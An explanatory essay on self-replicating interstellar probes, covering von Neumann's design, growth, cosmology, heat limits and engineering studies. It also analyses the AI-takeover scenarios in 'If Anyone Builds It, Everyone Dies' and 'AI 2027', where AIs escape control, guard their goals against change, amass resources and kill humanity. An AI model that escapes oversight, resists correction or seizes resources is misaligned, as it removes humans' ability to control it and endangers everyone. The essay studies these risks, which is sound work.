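# Self-replicating probes and galactic colonisation by a misaligned artificial intelligence

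## What the scenario says, and the background it needs

A self-replicating probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that travels to another star, builds copies of itself from the material it finds there, and sends the copies on to further stars. Scientists have discussed the idea since the 1970s, mostly while asking whether other civilisations might have sent such probes towards us. Writers on artificial intelligence have since suggested that an AI with goals its makers never intended could launch them from Earth. In the usual version of this scenario, the AI takes apart the Earth, or much of the Solar System, to make the probes, which then spread through the Milky Way and on to other galaxies.

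That story consists of six claims in a row, and any of them can be false even if everything before it is true.

1. Someone builds a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, with goals its makers did not intend. This fails if nobody ever builds machines that capable, or if the ones people build have the goals their makers meant them to have.
2. Humans lose control of it for good. This fails if people can still correct it, confine it or switch it off.
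3. The AI builds and runs an industry without human help, from mines to chip factories to power stations. This fails if some part of the supply chain goes on needing human hands.
4. It turns planetary matter into probes. Motive matters here as well as means, since an AI with a whole industry at its disposal might use it for something else and stay at home.
5. The probes copy themselves from star to star across the galaxy. This fails if they cannot survive the voyage, or cannot rebuild everything they need on arrival.
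6. The expansion affects life elsewhere. This fails if there is no other life in the way, or if the probes leave it alone.

Each claim takes the earlier ones for granted, so the probability of the whole story is the product of six conditional probabilities. Someone who gives every step nine chances in ten arrives at about 53 per cent for the lot. Someone who gives every step an even chance arrives at less than 2 per cent. (Those inputs are there only to show the multiplication.)

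The later claims can be assessed even if the early ones are doubtful, because a probe flies and copies itself in the same way whoever launched it. Much of the scientific literature therefore contains little about the launcher. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, models an "infection" of any kind that spreads between galaxies and makes the places it reaches uninhabitable. The model's only inputs are the rate at which infections start, their speed and a starting date, and self-replicating probes are only one possible kind of infection. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) is closer to this scenario. Its threshold for expansion is a space industry that AI runs by itself, with machines spreading rather than organisms migrating.

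### How a machine could copy itself

Living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and in the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could do the same. The difficulty is that many machines make things simpler than themselves. A lathe is more complicated than the bolts made on it, and a car factory is more complicated than a car. If that were true of all machines, each generation of a self-copying machine would be a little simpler than its parent, and the line would soon die out.

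His design, as Freitas and Merkle set it out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), has a constructor, which can build any machine whose description it receives; a copier, which duplicates descriptions; a controller, which switches the other two on and off; and a stored description of all three. Copying then goes like this:

1. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the stored description. There is now one machine with two descriptions.
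2. The controller starts the constructor, which reads the description and builds a second constructor, copier and controller.
3. The controller attaches the spare description to the new machine and lets it go.

If A is the constructor, B the copier, C the controller and φ(X) the description of X, then the original machine and its offspring are both (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

Von Neumann's machine uses its description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The description therefore only has to cover A, B and C. If it also had to include a drawing of itself, that drawing would need another drawing inside it, and so on without end. Biologists later found a similar division of labour in living cells, where ribosomes build proteins from genetic instructions and the enzyme DNA polymerase copies the DNA without acting on what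 it encodes. The match is not exact, as Freitas and Merkle note, since cells have complications of their own.

The description can also cover any further device D. If the machine is given the description φ(A + B + C + D), every generation will build D along with the copying machinery. If D is a rocket with instruments, the result is a probe. A copying error in the part of the description that covers D passes to every later generation, whereas an error in the part that covers A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

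Von Neumann worked out the logic of self-replication but left most of the engineering aside. His machine picks finished parts from an unlimited stock around it. He also worked on a version built on a grid of squares. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes an example whose body fills a block of 80 by 400 squares. The coded description trails behind it for another 150,000 squares, nearly five times the area of the body. A probe that lands on an unfamiliar moon finds rock and ice instead of finished parts, so it also has to carry instructions for making the parts. Engineers judge a design by its closure, the share of its own parts that it can make without outside supplies.

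People often call these spacecraft von Neumann probes, though there is no evidence that von Neumann ever thought of sending his machine to the stars. The spacecraft half of the idea goes back to the radio scientist Ronald Bracewell, who suggested in *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities* (1960) that an advanced society might send messenger probes to about a thousand stars. Each would wait in orbit, listen for radio signals and repeat them to whoever was transmitting. Bracewell's probes did not copy themselves. Michael Arbib combined self-replication with interstellar probes in 1974, according to Freitas and Merkle, and was already asking, "What if they start to mutate?"

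### Thirty doublings to a billion

*Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration* (1980) estimated that self-replicating probes work better than sending a separate Bracewell probe to each star when there are more than about a thousand stars to explore.

The number of self-replicating machines can grow exponentially. Suppose one machine copies itself in a year, and every machine then does the same each year without stopping. After n years there are 2ⁿ machines, which is about a thousand after ten years, a million after twenty, and a billion after thirty. If each doubling took 500 years instead, reaching a billion would take 15,000 years. Going from a billion machines to 400 billion, one for every star in the Milky Way on a high estimate, takes only nine more doublings. If a one-tonne machine could turn any material into copies of itself, the machines'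 total mass would pass that of the Earth, about 6 × 10²¹ tonnes, on the 73rd doubling. Half of all those machines would appear in that last doubling.

Growth like this continues only until something runs short, which on a single planet could well be energy. According to figures in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly two billion times the approximately 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that the Earth intercepts. A Dyson swarm, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, would capture much of a star's light with a very large number of solar collectors in orbit around it.

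Probes spreading among the stars eventually run short of room. Once every star near the launch point has a probe, only the probes at the outer edge have anywhere new to go. If that edge moves outward at a steady speed, the number of stars behind it grows with the cube of the elapsed time at first, and roughly with the square once the region is wider than the galaxy's disc is thick. Both kinds of growth are far slower than doubling at regular intervals, and distance then matters a great deal.

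### Distances and travel times

A light-year is the distance light covers in a year, about 9.5 trillion kilometres. The nearest star to the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is 4.25 light-years away, according to NASA's *Our Nearest Celestial Neighbor?* Existing spacecraft are very slow on this scale. NASA estimates that Voyager 1, which left Earth in 1977, will need about 40,000 years to come within 1.7 light-years of another star.

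Studies of interstellar probes often assume a speed of about a tenth of the speed of light, or 30,000 kilometres a second. Voyager 1 travels at about 17 kilometres a second. At a tenth of light speed, a probe takes ten years to cover each light-year, so it would reach Proxima Centauri in 42 or 43 years, ignoring the time it needs to speed up and slow down.

The Milky Way is a disc about 100,000 light-years across, with a few hundred billion stars and an age of roughly 13 billion years, according to ESA's *Anatomy of the Milky Way* (2018). The glossary entry *Milky Way* from astro4edu, an astronomy education office, gives a range of 100 to 400 billion stars, an age of 8 to 10 billion years for the disc, and a distance of 26,600 light-years from the Sun to the centre. At a tenth of light speed, a probe would take a million years to cross the whole disc, and one from our Solar System would take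 about 770,000 years to reach the far rim. Stops for copying would add to these times, but the million-year crossing is less than a ten-thousandth of the galaxy's 13 billion years.

### Why the expansion of space limits what anyone can reach

Probes travelling between galaxies face a different problem, because space is expanding. Distant galaxies are moving away from us, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Despite this expansion, gravity holds the Milky Way together and binds it to the other 54 members of the Local Group, our small cluster of neighbouring galaxies. Everything beyond the group moves steadily further away.

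Because the expansion of space is accelerating, some galaxies are out of reach even for a traveller with unlimited time. Expansion without acceleration would not necessarily have this effect. On the standard cosmological model, distances between galaxy groups will eventually double about every 12 billion years. The galaxies can be pictured as milestones along a road. If, for simplicity, the doubling has already settled to this rate, a ray of light that leaves today passes a certain number of milestones in its first 12 billion years. In the next 12 billion it passes half as many, because they are twice as far apart, then a quarter as many, and so on. The sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, so there is a milestone that the light keeps approaching but never passes.

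The same reasoning gives the farthest distance that light leaving now can ever cover. Measured on today's map of the galaxies, it is the integral of c/a(t) over all future time, where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the factor by which space has stretched since today. If the doubling time T is constant, the integral equals cT/ln 2, or about 17 billion light-years for T = 12 billion years. Ord, who uses the full cosmological model, gets 16.5 billion. Cosmologists call the boundary at this distance the event horizon, and only a universe with accelerating expansion has one, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). Fewer than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can see lie inside it. We see the others by light that left them long ago, but nothing that leaves here now can ever reach them.

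The reachable universe, meaning the region that a probe launched now could ever reach, depends on the probe's engine as well as on cosmology. A probe that maintains a fixed fraction of light speed can travel that same fraction of the distance light can, so at a tenth of light speed the region's radius falls to 1.65 billion light-years. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the region contains a thousandth of the matter that light could reach. These figures assume that the probe or its descendants keep accelerating back up to speed, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes.

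The reachable region also shrinks with time. Its 16.5-billion-light-year radius loses about one light-year every year, and in around 150 billion years nothing outside the Local Group will be reachable at any speed. Ord adds that the standard cosmological model is not settled. If the expansion did not keep accelerating, these limits would need recalculating, and there might be no such horizon.

### The Fermi question and the Great Filter

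A probe could cross the galaxy in a million years, and the galaxy has existed for thousands of times as long. This raises the Fermi question, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a universe that seems old and large enough for many. The interstellar-travel site Centauri Dreams recounts that the astronomer Michael Hart gave the question an influential form in 1975, starting from the observation that there are no extraterrestrials on Earth, and that the physicist Frank Tipler later brought self-replicating probes into it.

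The Great Filter is the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever step or steps make it very rare for dead matter to give rise to a civilisation that spreads through space. It could lie in our past, for instance at the origin of life, or ahead of societies that, like ours, have not yet left their home system.

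## Two published stories in which an AI turns the Earth into probes

Two widely read accounts of an AI catastrophe end with machines from Earth spreading into space after nearly all humans have died, though the two AIs treat the Earth very differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell one in chapter 9 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The other is the "race" ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story with two endings. In that ending, an AI company presses on despite signs that its system is working against it.

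### What the machines do after humans lose control

In the book, an AI called Sable escapes its makers' control and, three years after leaving the laboratory, makes itself a superintelligence. Existing robots and power stations are crude by its standards, so it spends about a week developing "neo-ribosomes", factories a few nanometres across that do the work of the ribosomes in living cells, but with stronger materials. They lead to self-copying molecular machines that are as strong as diamond, are made from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and may double in number every hour.

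The machines build fusion reactors that run on hydrogen and boron. The reactors multiply until the main difficulty is removing their heat. The AI lets the planet warm until the oceans boil, using the water as coolant for a burst of power generation. If that does not kill the last humans, they die when solar collectors replace the crops or a Dyson swarm cuts off the sunlight. Finally the AI turns the Earth and the other solid planets into computers, factories and interstellar probes. The probes use up other stars and planets, along with any young life on them.

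In *AI 2027*, a story by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, misaligned AIs from the United States and China combine into a single system, which kills almost everyone in 2030. By then its robot economy has filled large parts of the ocean and is covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. The robots then spread through the Solar System, and by 2035 they have launched "trillions of tons" of planetary material and made it into rings of satellites around the Sun. Data centres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth. The AI stores genomes and brain scans of Earth's former inhabitants, and it has bred human-like creatures that sit in offices approving of its results.

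The story ends before any ship has left for another star, so the probes are only implied. Its last lines give the distances to Alpha Centauri and the edge of the galaxy, followed by the theoretical expectation of no aliens for another fifty million light-years, a figure from models of expanding civilisations. They also describe a glorious future for "Earth-born civilization" without us.

The AI in this story launches trillions of tons of material, but five trillion tonnes is less than a billionth of the Earth's mass. Spread over the globe as rock, it would make a layer less than four millimetres thick. This AI reshapes the Earth's surface and leaves the planet intact underneath, whereas Sable consumes all of it.

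### Which parts are predictions

Yudkowsky and Soares present most of their details as illustrations, including how the company builds Sable and how Sable escapes. They compare the situation to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves. They predict outright only that humanity loses if companies and countries keep racing to build superintelligence.

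On the book's website, in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call Chapter 9 their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". They regard the specific machines in it as speculative. They are more confident that a superintelligence's technology would operate close to the physical limits, whatever machines it used, and they think it "very likely" that the consequences would reach beyond one planet.

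Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed at "predictive accuracy" throughout, but they are much less sure of the later parts and consider the story well grounded only through the end of 2026. They also use chess, but to make the more modest point that guessing the strategy of an AI that outclasses the best humans is like guessing the moves of a much better player.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, said the team tried to get the main points right, such as the date and the misalignment, and then filled in specifics they knew were unlikely. He recalled giving the AI's exact goal a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. The team gave little thought to exactly how long the gap between superintelligence and takeover would be. Lifland also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at under 50 per cent, although the one in the story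 does.

The forecasters have since moved their dates both earlier and later. When the story came out in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for superhuman AI, though their medians (the dates they thought it was as likely to arrive before as after) were later. Kokotajlo's median for an AI at least as good as top experts at almost every cognitive task then moved from 2028 to about 2030. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the story's pace.

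After that the dates came closer again. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August the project put progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They were responding to an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. They estimated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the story.

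All these revised dates are for AI research. The 2035 launches also depend on how fast factories can multiply, which is a separate guess.

### How fast an industry could double

The human economy doubles about every twenty years, but the AI Futures Project identifies several things that multiply faster. The cars that a modern factory turns out within twelve months weigh about as much as the factory itself, so a robot economy run by superintelligences might reproduce itself at least that quickly. Plants and insects can double in weeks. The group also imagines an indigestible alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. That is more than enough time, since a cell a thousandth of a millimetre across would need only about 88 doublings, or 44 days.

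The story's growth rate is near the slow end of this range. The robot economy of 2028 would double in about a year on its own. Overall growth speeds up by "about 1.5 orders of magnitude", a factor of roughly thirty, which would shorten a twenty-year doubling time to about eight months.

The car factory is a weaker comparison than it seems, because it makes only cars and buys its steel, glass, tyres and chips from suppliers that need factories and mines of their own. A robot economy with full closure would have to reproduce all of those as well. Algae build everything they need from simple ingredients in days, so fast copying is possible for some kinds of machinery, but an economy that launches probes would also have to make rockets, which algae do not.

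Sable's hourly doubling is slower than the copying speeds calculated for some theoretical designs. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) cites a calculation by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler that a molecular factory could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. Freitas's own estimate for a minimal self-copying machine of 70 million atoms is 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to copy themselves. Nobody has built either machine, and both times assume that the right atoms are at hand. Freitas found that sulphur was the scarcest ingredient in the environment for some early designs, and that waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

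### Waste heat as a limit on growth

Machines that double every hour have a problem with waste heat, however clever they are. Nearly all the energy they use becomes heat, and a planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. In the 1960s, the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko calculated that if energy use kept growing at the rate of the time, in less than two hundred years the heat people produced would rival the energy coming from the Sun. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) quotes his calculation.

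Freitas worked out the limit for self-copying machines. "Ecophagy" is his word for the consumption of a planet's living things by such machines, and he wanted to know how quickly it could happen. A body radiates power in proportion to its surface area and to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If R is the Earth's radius, T its average surface temperature in kelvins, σ a physical constant and ε a measure of how well the surface radiates (1 is perfect, and Freitas uses 0.97), then

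heat from industry + heat from sunlight = 4πR²εσT⁴.

Sunlight supplies 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. With his other values, industry can therefore release 2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts at a steady temperature T. At 373 K, the boiling point of water, this is about 3.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or about twice the heat from sunlight. The formula leaves out greenhouse gases, so the true limit is lower.

Human industry is well below this ceiling but would not need many doublings to reach it. People used about 1.2 × 10¹³ watts in 1998, according to Freitas (1999) in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. Fifteen doublings would raise the Earth's average surface temperature to boiling point. They would take fifteen years at the pace of the early robot economy in *AI 2027*, or fifteen hours at Sable's pace.

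Once heat limits the machines' growth, a short copying time hardly helps. In one of Freitas's examples, the machines can copy themselves in 100 seconds, they release 100 megajoules of heat for each kilogram of new machinery, and the planet can get no warmer than 300 K (27 °C). Heat starts to slow them when their mass reaches 0.001 per cent of the mass of all living matter. Their last 17 doublings would take less than half an hour without the heat limit, but take about seven months with it.

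Freitas concluded from this that defenders would have time to notice the warming and respond. Peter McCluskey objected that machines could chop up most of the living world first and digest it later, which is the step that produces the heat. In the two stories, nobody is left to respond, and the heat matters only because it slows industry.

Freitas also thought that rock was fairly safe because it contains so little energy. Natural radioactivity supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, and his nanomachines need at least 100,000 watts. The book's fusion reactors would provide another source of energy. By his figures, a kilogram of the Earth's crust contains about three milligrams of boron. Fusing it with hydrogen would release around 180 megajoules, more than the 100 he allows for building a kilogram of machinery. If the reactors worked as Yudkowsky and Soares describe, crustal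 rock would contain enough fuel for its own conversion, and heat would be the limit.

Boiling the oceans avoids the heat limit for a while. Freitas gives their mass as 1.36 × 10²¹ kilograms and the temperature of most of the water as about 4 °C. Warming it to 100 °C takes about 5 × 10²⁶ joules, and turning it into steam takes another 3 × 10²⁷. The total is a little under 4 × 10²⁷ joules, about ten seconds of the Sun's output. All the sunlight that reaches the Earth would take about 650 years to boil the oceans, even if no heat escaped.

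Once the industry reaches the boiling-point limit of 3.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, the oceans could absorb the excess heat for about eight years if the industry doubles every year, or about 21 hours if it doubles every hour. After that, the heat would remain in an atmosphere full of steam. Water vapour is a powerful greenhouse gas, so the planet would also cool less effectively than before.

Converting the whole planet is a much larger job. The table applies Freitas's formula to the Earth's mass, with two values for the heat released per kilogram of finished machinery. Freitas considered 100 megajoules realistic for foreseeable designs. Drexler thought the lower value, 0.1 megajoules, was theoretically possible with nearly reversible chemistry, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it.

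| Average surface temperature | Heat industry can release | Time to convert the Earth at 100 MJ/kg | Time at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 °C | 5 × 10¹⁶ W | 370 million years | 370,000 years |
| 100 °C | 4 × 10¹⁷ W | 50 million years | 50,000 years |
| 727 °C | 3 × 10¹⁹ W | 680,000 years | 680 years |
| 1,727 °C | 4 × 10²⁰ W | 42,000 years | 42 years |

The highest temperature is close to the softening point of sapphire, which Freitas took to be about the most any such machine could withstand. Even at that temperature, a planet that stays in one piece takes decades to convert with near-perfect chemistry and tens of thousands of years without it. Spreading the material out in space would shorten this by giving it far more surface to radiate heat from. Lifting it there also takes a great deal of energy, which is part of Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation of a launch to every reachable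 galaxy. The hourly doubling in the book could therefore describe the first days of Sable's industry, but not the conversion of the planet.

### Why an AI would keep taking more

An overheated planet gives an AI a reason to move industry into space, but it does not explain why the AI would want so much industry.

The usual explanation is that the AI has an open-ended goal, one for which more is always better, such as proving theorems, running physics experiments or making as many copies as possible of some object. Each of these requires machines, which require matter and energy, and the planets of a billion stars provide far more of both than the planets of one. Very different goals therefore lead to the same behaviour, even in an AI that doesn't hate humans. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence.

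The argument holds only if one solar system is not enough to satisfy the AI's goal and results far away and far in the future still count towards it. An AI that discounted the future by 1 per cent a year would give a result a thousand years away about 1/23,000 of the weight of the same result today, so it would have little reason to send probes across the galaxy.

The route is more direct in *AI 2027*, where training rewards an AI for gathering knowledge and resources because these help with its tasks, and the AI ends up wanting them for their own sake. It then builds a successor whose one goal is to make the world safe for the first AI by accumulating power and removing threats. An AI with that goal expands almost by definition. Lifland recalled giving this goal a 10 or 20 per cent chance, though many other open-ended goals would lead to the same expansion.

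An AI might be easier to please. The economics writer Noah Smith, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), points out that as people have grown richer, their consumption of goods has levelled off and they spend more on services instead. He also suggests letting a fairly smart AI rewrite its own goals, so that it could turn itself into "a harmless stoner" rather than pursue anything in the outside world.

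An AI that did this would be harmless, or nearly so. But it would judge the change by its existing goals, and by those the change would be a disaster, because nobody would be left to pursue them. The AIs in both stories try to avoid such a change. Sable puts off improving itself until it can do so without altering its preferences, and the AI in *AI 2027* works hard to give its successor the right goal. A company would also probably retrain or replace an AI that preferred bliss to work, so the AIs that remain in use would tend to be the ones that keep working.

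An AI is more likely to stay at home if its goal can be finished, such as completing one particular task. The standard reply is that it could never be completely certain it had succeeded, so it would keep adding checks, spare parts and defences. That gives it a reason to take more resources than the task needs, but a much weaker reason to take a galaxy, since each extra precaution adds less certainty than the last and brings its own risks.

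Caution can be a reason to expand or to stay at home. A careful AI might stay because it feared that its probes would change as they copied themselves and come back as rivals. It could not supervise them closely, because an order takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star. An AI that had learned to pass its goals on intact to its successors, as both stories assume, would have less to fear.

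The two stories differ on whether a careful AI would wait before expanding. Sable expands without delay because stars are burning through their fuel and galaxies are receding out of reach. The AI in *AI 2027* waits for years, until it is sure it can manage without humans. Lifland told AXRP that the galaxies lost by waiting are too small a share to matter much.

Ord's figures support Lifland. The reachable universe loses only about one part in 5.5 billion of its volume each year, so the AI would have hardly any reason to hurry, though it would have a reason to go eventually. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it raised the AI's chance of success by even a billionth.

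### Why it might not leave the Earth alone

If an AI loses so little by waiting a year, it should also lose little by sparing one planet. The Earth receives only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, and the Sun is one of hundreds of billions of stars in this galaxy alone.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's 170 billion dollars is about 77 dollars, and Arnault will not send you 77 dollars merely because it is a tiny part of his fortune. *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that an indifferent AI can take both the Sun and the living world, so long as each yields more energy than collecting it requires.

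An AI that spared the Earth would also give up more than sunlight. The Earth contains about half the mass of the Sun's four rocky planets, so an AI that meant to use all four would lose a good deal of nearby material. It would also have to limit its early industry, because all its factories would be on the Earth at the start. By Freitas's formula, an industry that warmed the planet by no more than about 4 °C would have to stop growing about five doublings earlier than one that let the planet reach boiling point.

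Even at one doubling a year, however, five doublings would take only five years. *Singularity heat waste*, a 2006 post to a futurist mailing list, proposed building outward from the asteroid belt, which would largely spare the Earth but add a delay of decades to centuries. The reachable universe shrinks by one part in 5.5 billion a year, so a century's delay would lose about two parts in 100 million of it. That is more than the share of sunlight suggests, but still a very small loss.

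The outcome then depends on whether the AI cares about humans at all. Yudkowsky's comparison works if the AI has no more interest in us than Arnault has in a stranger's request for money. If it gave human survival even a millionth of the weight of everything else it wanted, it would value our survival far more than what it lost by the century's delay. In *AI 2027*, the AI cares almost nothing for human preferences, much as most people care almost nothing for those of insects.

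In the story the AI wipes out humanity, but Lifland is less sure that it would. He told the AXRP podcast that keeping people alive would slow the AI's industry only a little, and that it could move them to somewhere like Antarctica. Slight concern for humans might be enough for the AI to spare them. Another possible reason he gave is acausal trade, a kind of unspoken bargain between parties who never communicate, in this case with distant aliens who care what happens to humans.

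One reason for an AI to act against people does not depend on the Earth's value as raw material. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that humans who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival. The AI could prevent this by taking away their computers and chip factories. Killing them would also work, but an AI with complete control of the planet would not need to.

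An AI that cared slightly about humans might not preserve the Earth as we know it. It might move people elsewhere and use the planet anyway, or count stored brain scans as survival, as the AI in *AI 2027* may do. Even if it left the Earth untouched, it could build the probes from Mercury or the asteroids.

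## Designs for a machine that copies itself from raw rock

An AI in control of the Earth could use every mine, refinery and chip factory on the planet to build its first probes. Those probes would arrive at stars with no industry, where each would have to make copies of itself from rock, ice and gas. Freitas and Merkle credit Freitas himself with the first quantitative engineering study of such a probe, in 1979–80. Later engineers have mostly worked on easier versions of the problem, closer to Earth.

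### A 500-tonne package that grows into a factory

Freitas began with Daedalus, the British Interplanetary Society's 1970s design for an uncrewed fusion-powered ship that would fly past Barnard's star, about six light-years away. A probe that copies itself has to stop, so it needs fuel for braking and more fuel to get that braking fuel up to speed. With this extra fuel, his ship would have a launch mass of 10.7 million tonnes, roughly 200 times that of Daedalus, for a payload of about 1,000 tonnes. On its way to Barnard's star, it would take four years to reach 12 per cent of the speed of light, coast for 43 years and brake for another four.

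On arrival it goes into orbit around a small moon of a gas giant and lowers about 500 tonnes of equipment to the surface. This is the replicator. Most of it, 443 tonnes, is a package that Freitas calls SEED, and the rest includes repair robots and a power supply from the ship's last stage. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) complains that people tend to picture a self-copying machine as a kind of bacterium, when a collection of different machines is more plausible. Freitas's design has thirteen kinds, which work in this order:

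1. Mining robots dig up ore, and crawlers carry it to refineries, which separate out the elements.
2. Other robots turn the elements into alloys, plastics and semiconductors, make parts from them, and assemble the parts into standard modules.
3. For 500 years these modules go into more robots and refineries. The equipment grows by about 1.3 per cent a year, doubling every 52 years, until it is a factory of 346,000 tonnes.
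4. For the next 500 years the factory builds a probe. Balloon-borne plants in the gas giant's atmosphere collect about 10 million tonnes of helium-3 and deuterium, the fuel for its engines, and 100 tankers bring it to the moon.
5. The factory's computers copy the blueprint into a new SEED, and the probe leaves.

The replication time is therefore about 1,000 years. After that the factory can launch another probe every 500 years, perhaps nine in all before it wears out. If SEED started on the new probe straight away instead of growing the factory first, the probe would take 390,000 years to build.

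Freitas chose the 500-year periods himself and then worked out how large the factory would have to be. Fuel makes up about 94 per cent of the probe's mass, and the design uses 21 balloons to collect it because 21 can finish in 500 years. More balloons would finish sooner. If SEED grew for 1,000 years instead of 500, it would reach 270 million tonnes and could launch three probes every two years. If it doubled every year, like the early robot economy in *AI 2027*, it would reach 346,000 tonnes in about ten years.

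Scarce elements are a harder problem. The factory has to process 3,860 kilograms of ore a second, about two-thirds of it to obtain molybdenum, which makes up less than two parts per million of the rock. The probe contains 64,000 tonnes of the metal. Freitas thought that a design using more common elements might cut the probe's mass or its replication time at least tenfold.

The study is a budget of masses and energy, and nobody could build a probe from it. To estimate what SEED contains, Freitas scaled down the materials that the United States consumed from 1972 to 1976, leaving out a few such as carbon black for tyres. He assumed refineries ten times as productive for their mass as those of the time, and noted that nobody had designed a starship of this size. His figures show that the scheme is consistent if every machine in it works. A much lighter replicator would change these figures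 completely, and Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation for launching probes to every reachable galaxy assumes a 30-gram replicator.

### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

Also in 1980, Freitas took part in a NASA summer study that designed a self-copying factory for the Moon. It would grow from a seed of 100 tons, according to Freitas (1981). NASA's *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) describes a remotely controlled plant whose copies could also copy themselves, and *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) lists space probes, planetary landers and seed factories for other worlds among the factory's possible products. The team thought complete closure was achievable in principle but partial closure was more practical at first. Partial closure is a reasonable compromise on the Moon, where a rocket from Earth can deliver the missing parts in a few days, but it is useless around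 another star.

Complete closure is hard to achieve because, as *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out, the factory must also make all the tools that make its parts. Making a bearing, for example, requires a grinding machine, which itself needs bearings, a motor and an abrasive harder than steel. Making the abrasive requires a furnace.

*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a probe based on existing or nearly existing technology. It would weigh less than 100 kilograms, mine asteroids with a robotic arm, and print parts from a mixture of metal powder and an organic binder. Borgue and Hein estimated that it could copy 70 per cent of its own mass. Each copy would also need about 23 kilograms of chips, solar cells, optics and wiring from Earth. They judged full self-copying to be beyond the AI and printing technology of the time, but thought that a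 probe able to copy part of itself could fly within ten years.

The 70 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all of the 47 kilograms the probe can copy is mining and printing equipment. A conventional probe without that equipment would weigh 25 kilograms, and the self-copying probe could make only 2 kilograms of that. Each copy therefore saves little launch mass, and the total falls below that of conventional probes only after about 17 copies. Raising closure to 75 per cent would cut that to seven copies, and 90 per cent would cut it to four.

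Imported parts also end exponential growth. If every copy needs a 23-kilogram kit from home, the number of copies can't exceed the number of kits. Putting one of these probes at each of 400 billion stars would take about nine billion tonnes of parts. A better design reduces the need for imports, but even at 99 per cent closure, a 500-tonne replicator needs five tonnes of imported parts for every copy. A probe on its own at another star stops multiplying when its stock runs out.

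Computer chips are usually the hardest parts for such a machine to make. They weigh almost nothing, so a design can have high closure by mass and still be unable to make the parts that run it. They also need extremely pure materials and very precise machinery. Freitas estimated, based on 1970s factories, that a robot doing one person's work would make ordinary parts about 1,600 times as fast, by weight, as chips. To make the new factory's computers at a steady rate, SEED would have had to arrive with about 700 tonnes of robots to make the chips and about 700 tonnes more to assemble the circuits, far more than its entire mass.

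He got round this by putting half of the allotted machinery to work copying itself for 267 years, and only then converting it to electronics. Even so, the robots that make and assemble parts account for 37 per cent of SEED. The calculation is based on 1970s chips and treats making them as slow but otherwise ordinary work. A modern chip factory depends on separate industries for its optics, vacuum equipment and chemicals, and a self-copying machine would need a small version of each.

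A self-replicating probe would not need to make all its own parts from the start. In *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, Metzger and colleagues (2012) proposed starting on the Moon with simple machines, controlled remotely from Earth, that cannot fully copy themselves, and working up to full closure, the ability to make every part they need. They estimated that this would take about 20 years and as little as 12 tonnes of equipment landed from Earth. The Moon would then have between 156 and 40,000 tonnes of machinery and between 60 and 100,000 humanoid robots. An interstellar probe could follow the same course if it brought enough chips to run its first factory until the factory could make more. The factory would then reach full closure before its first launch.

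### What engineers have built so far

The self-copying hardware that exists puts itself together from ready-made parts, like von Neumann's machine, according to Borgue and Hein.

The boldest claim that engineers are close to going further comes from *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022), by Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa. He argues that every robot is an arrangement of electric motors and the electronics that control them, so a machine that could print both from local materials could print any robot, including itself. He would replace chips with vacuum tubes, the glass valves used in early radios and computers, because they need only a handful of materials, such as tungsten, nickel and glass. Vacuum tubes are bulky, so he would wire them as analogue neural networks, which he expects to take up less room.

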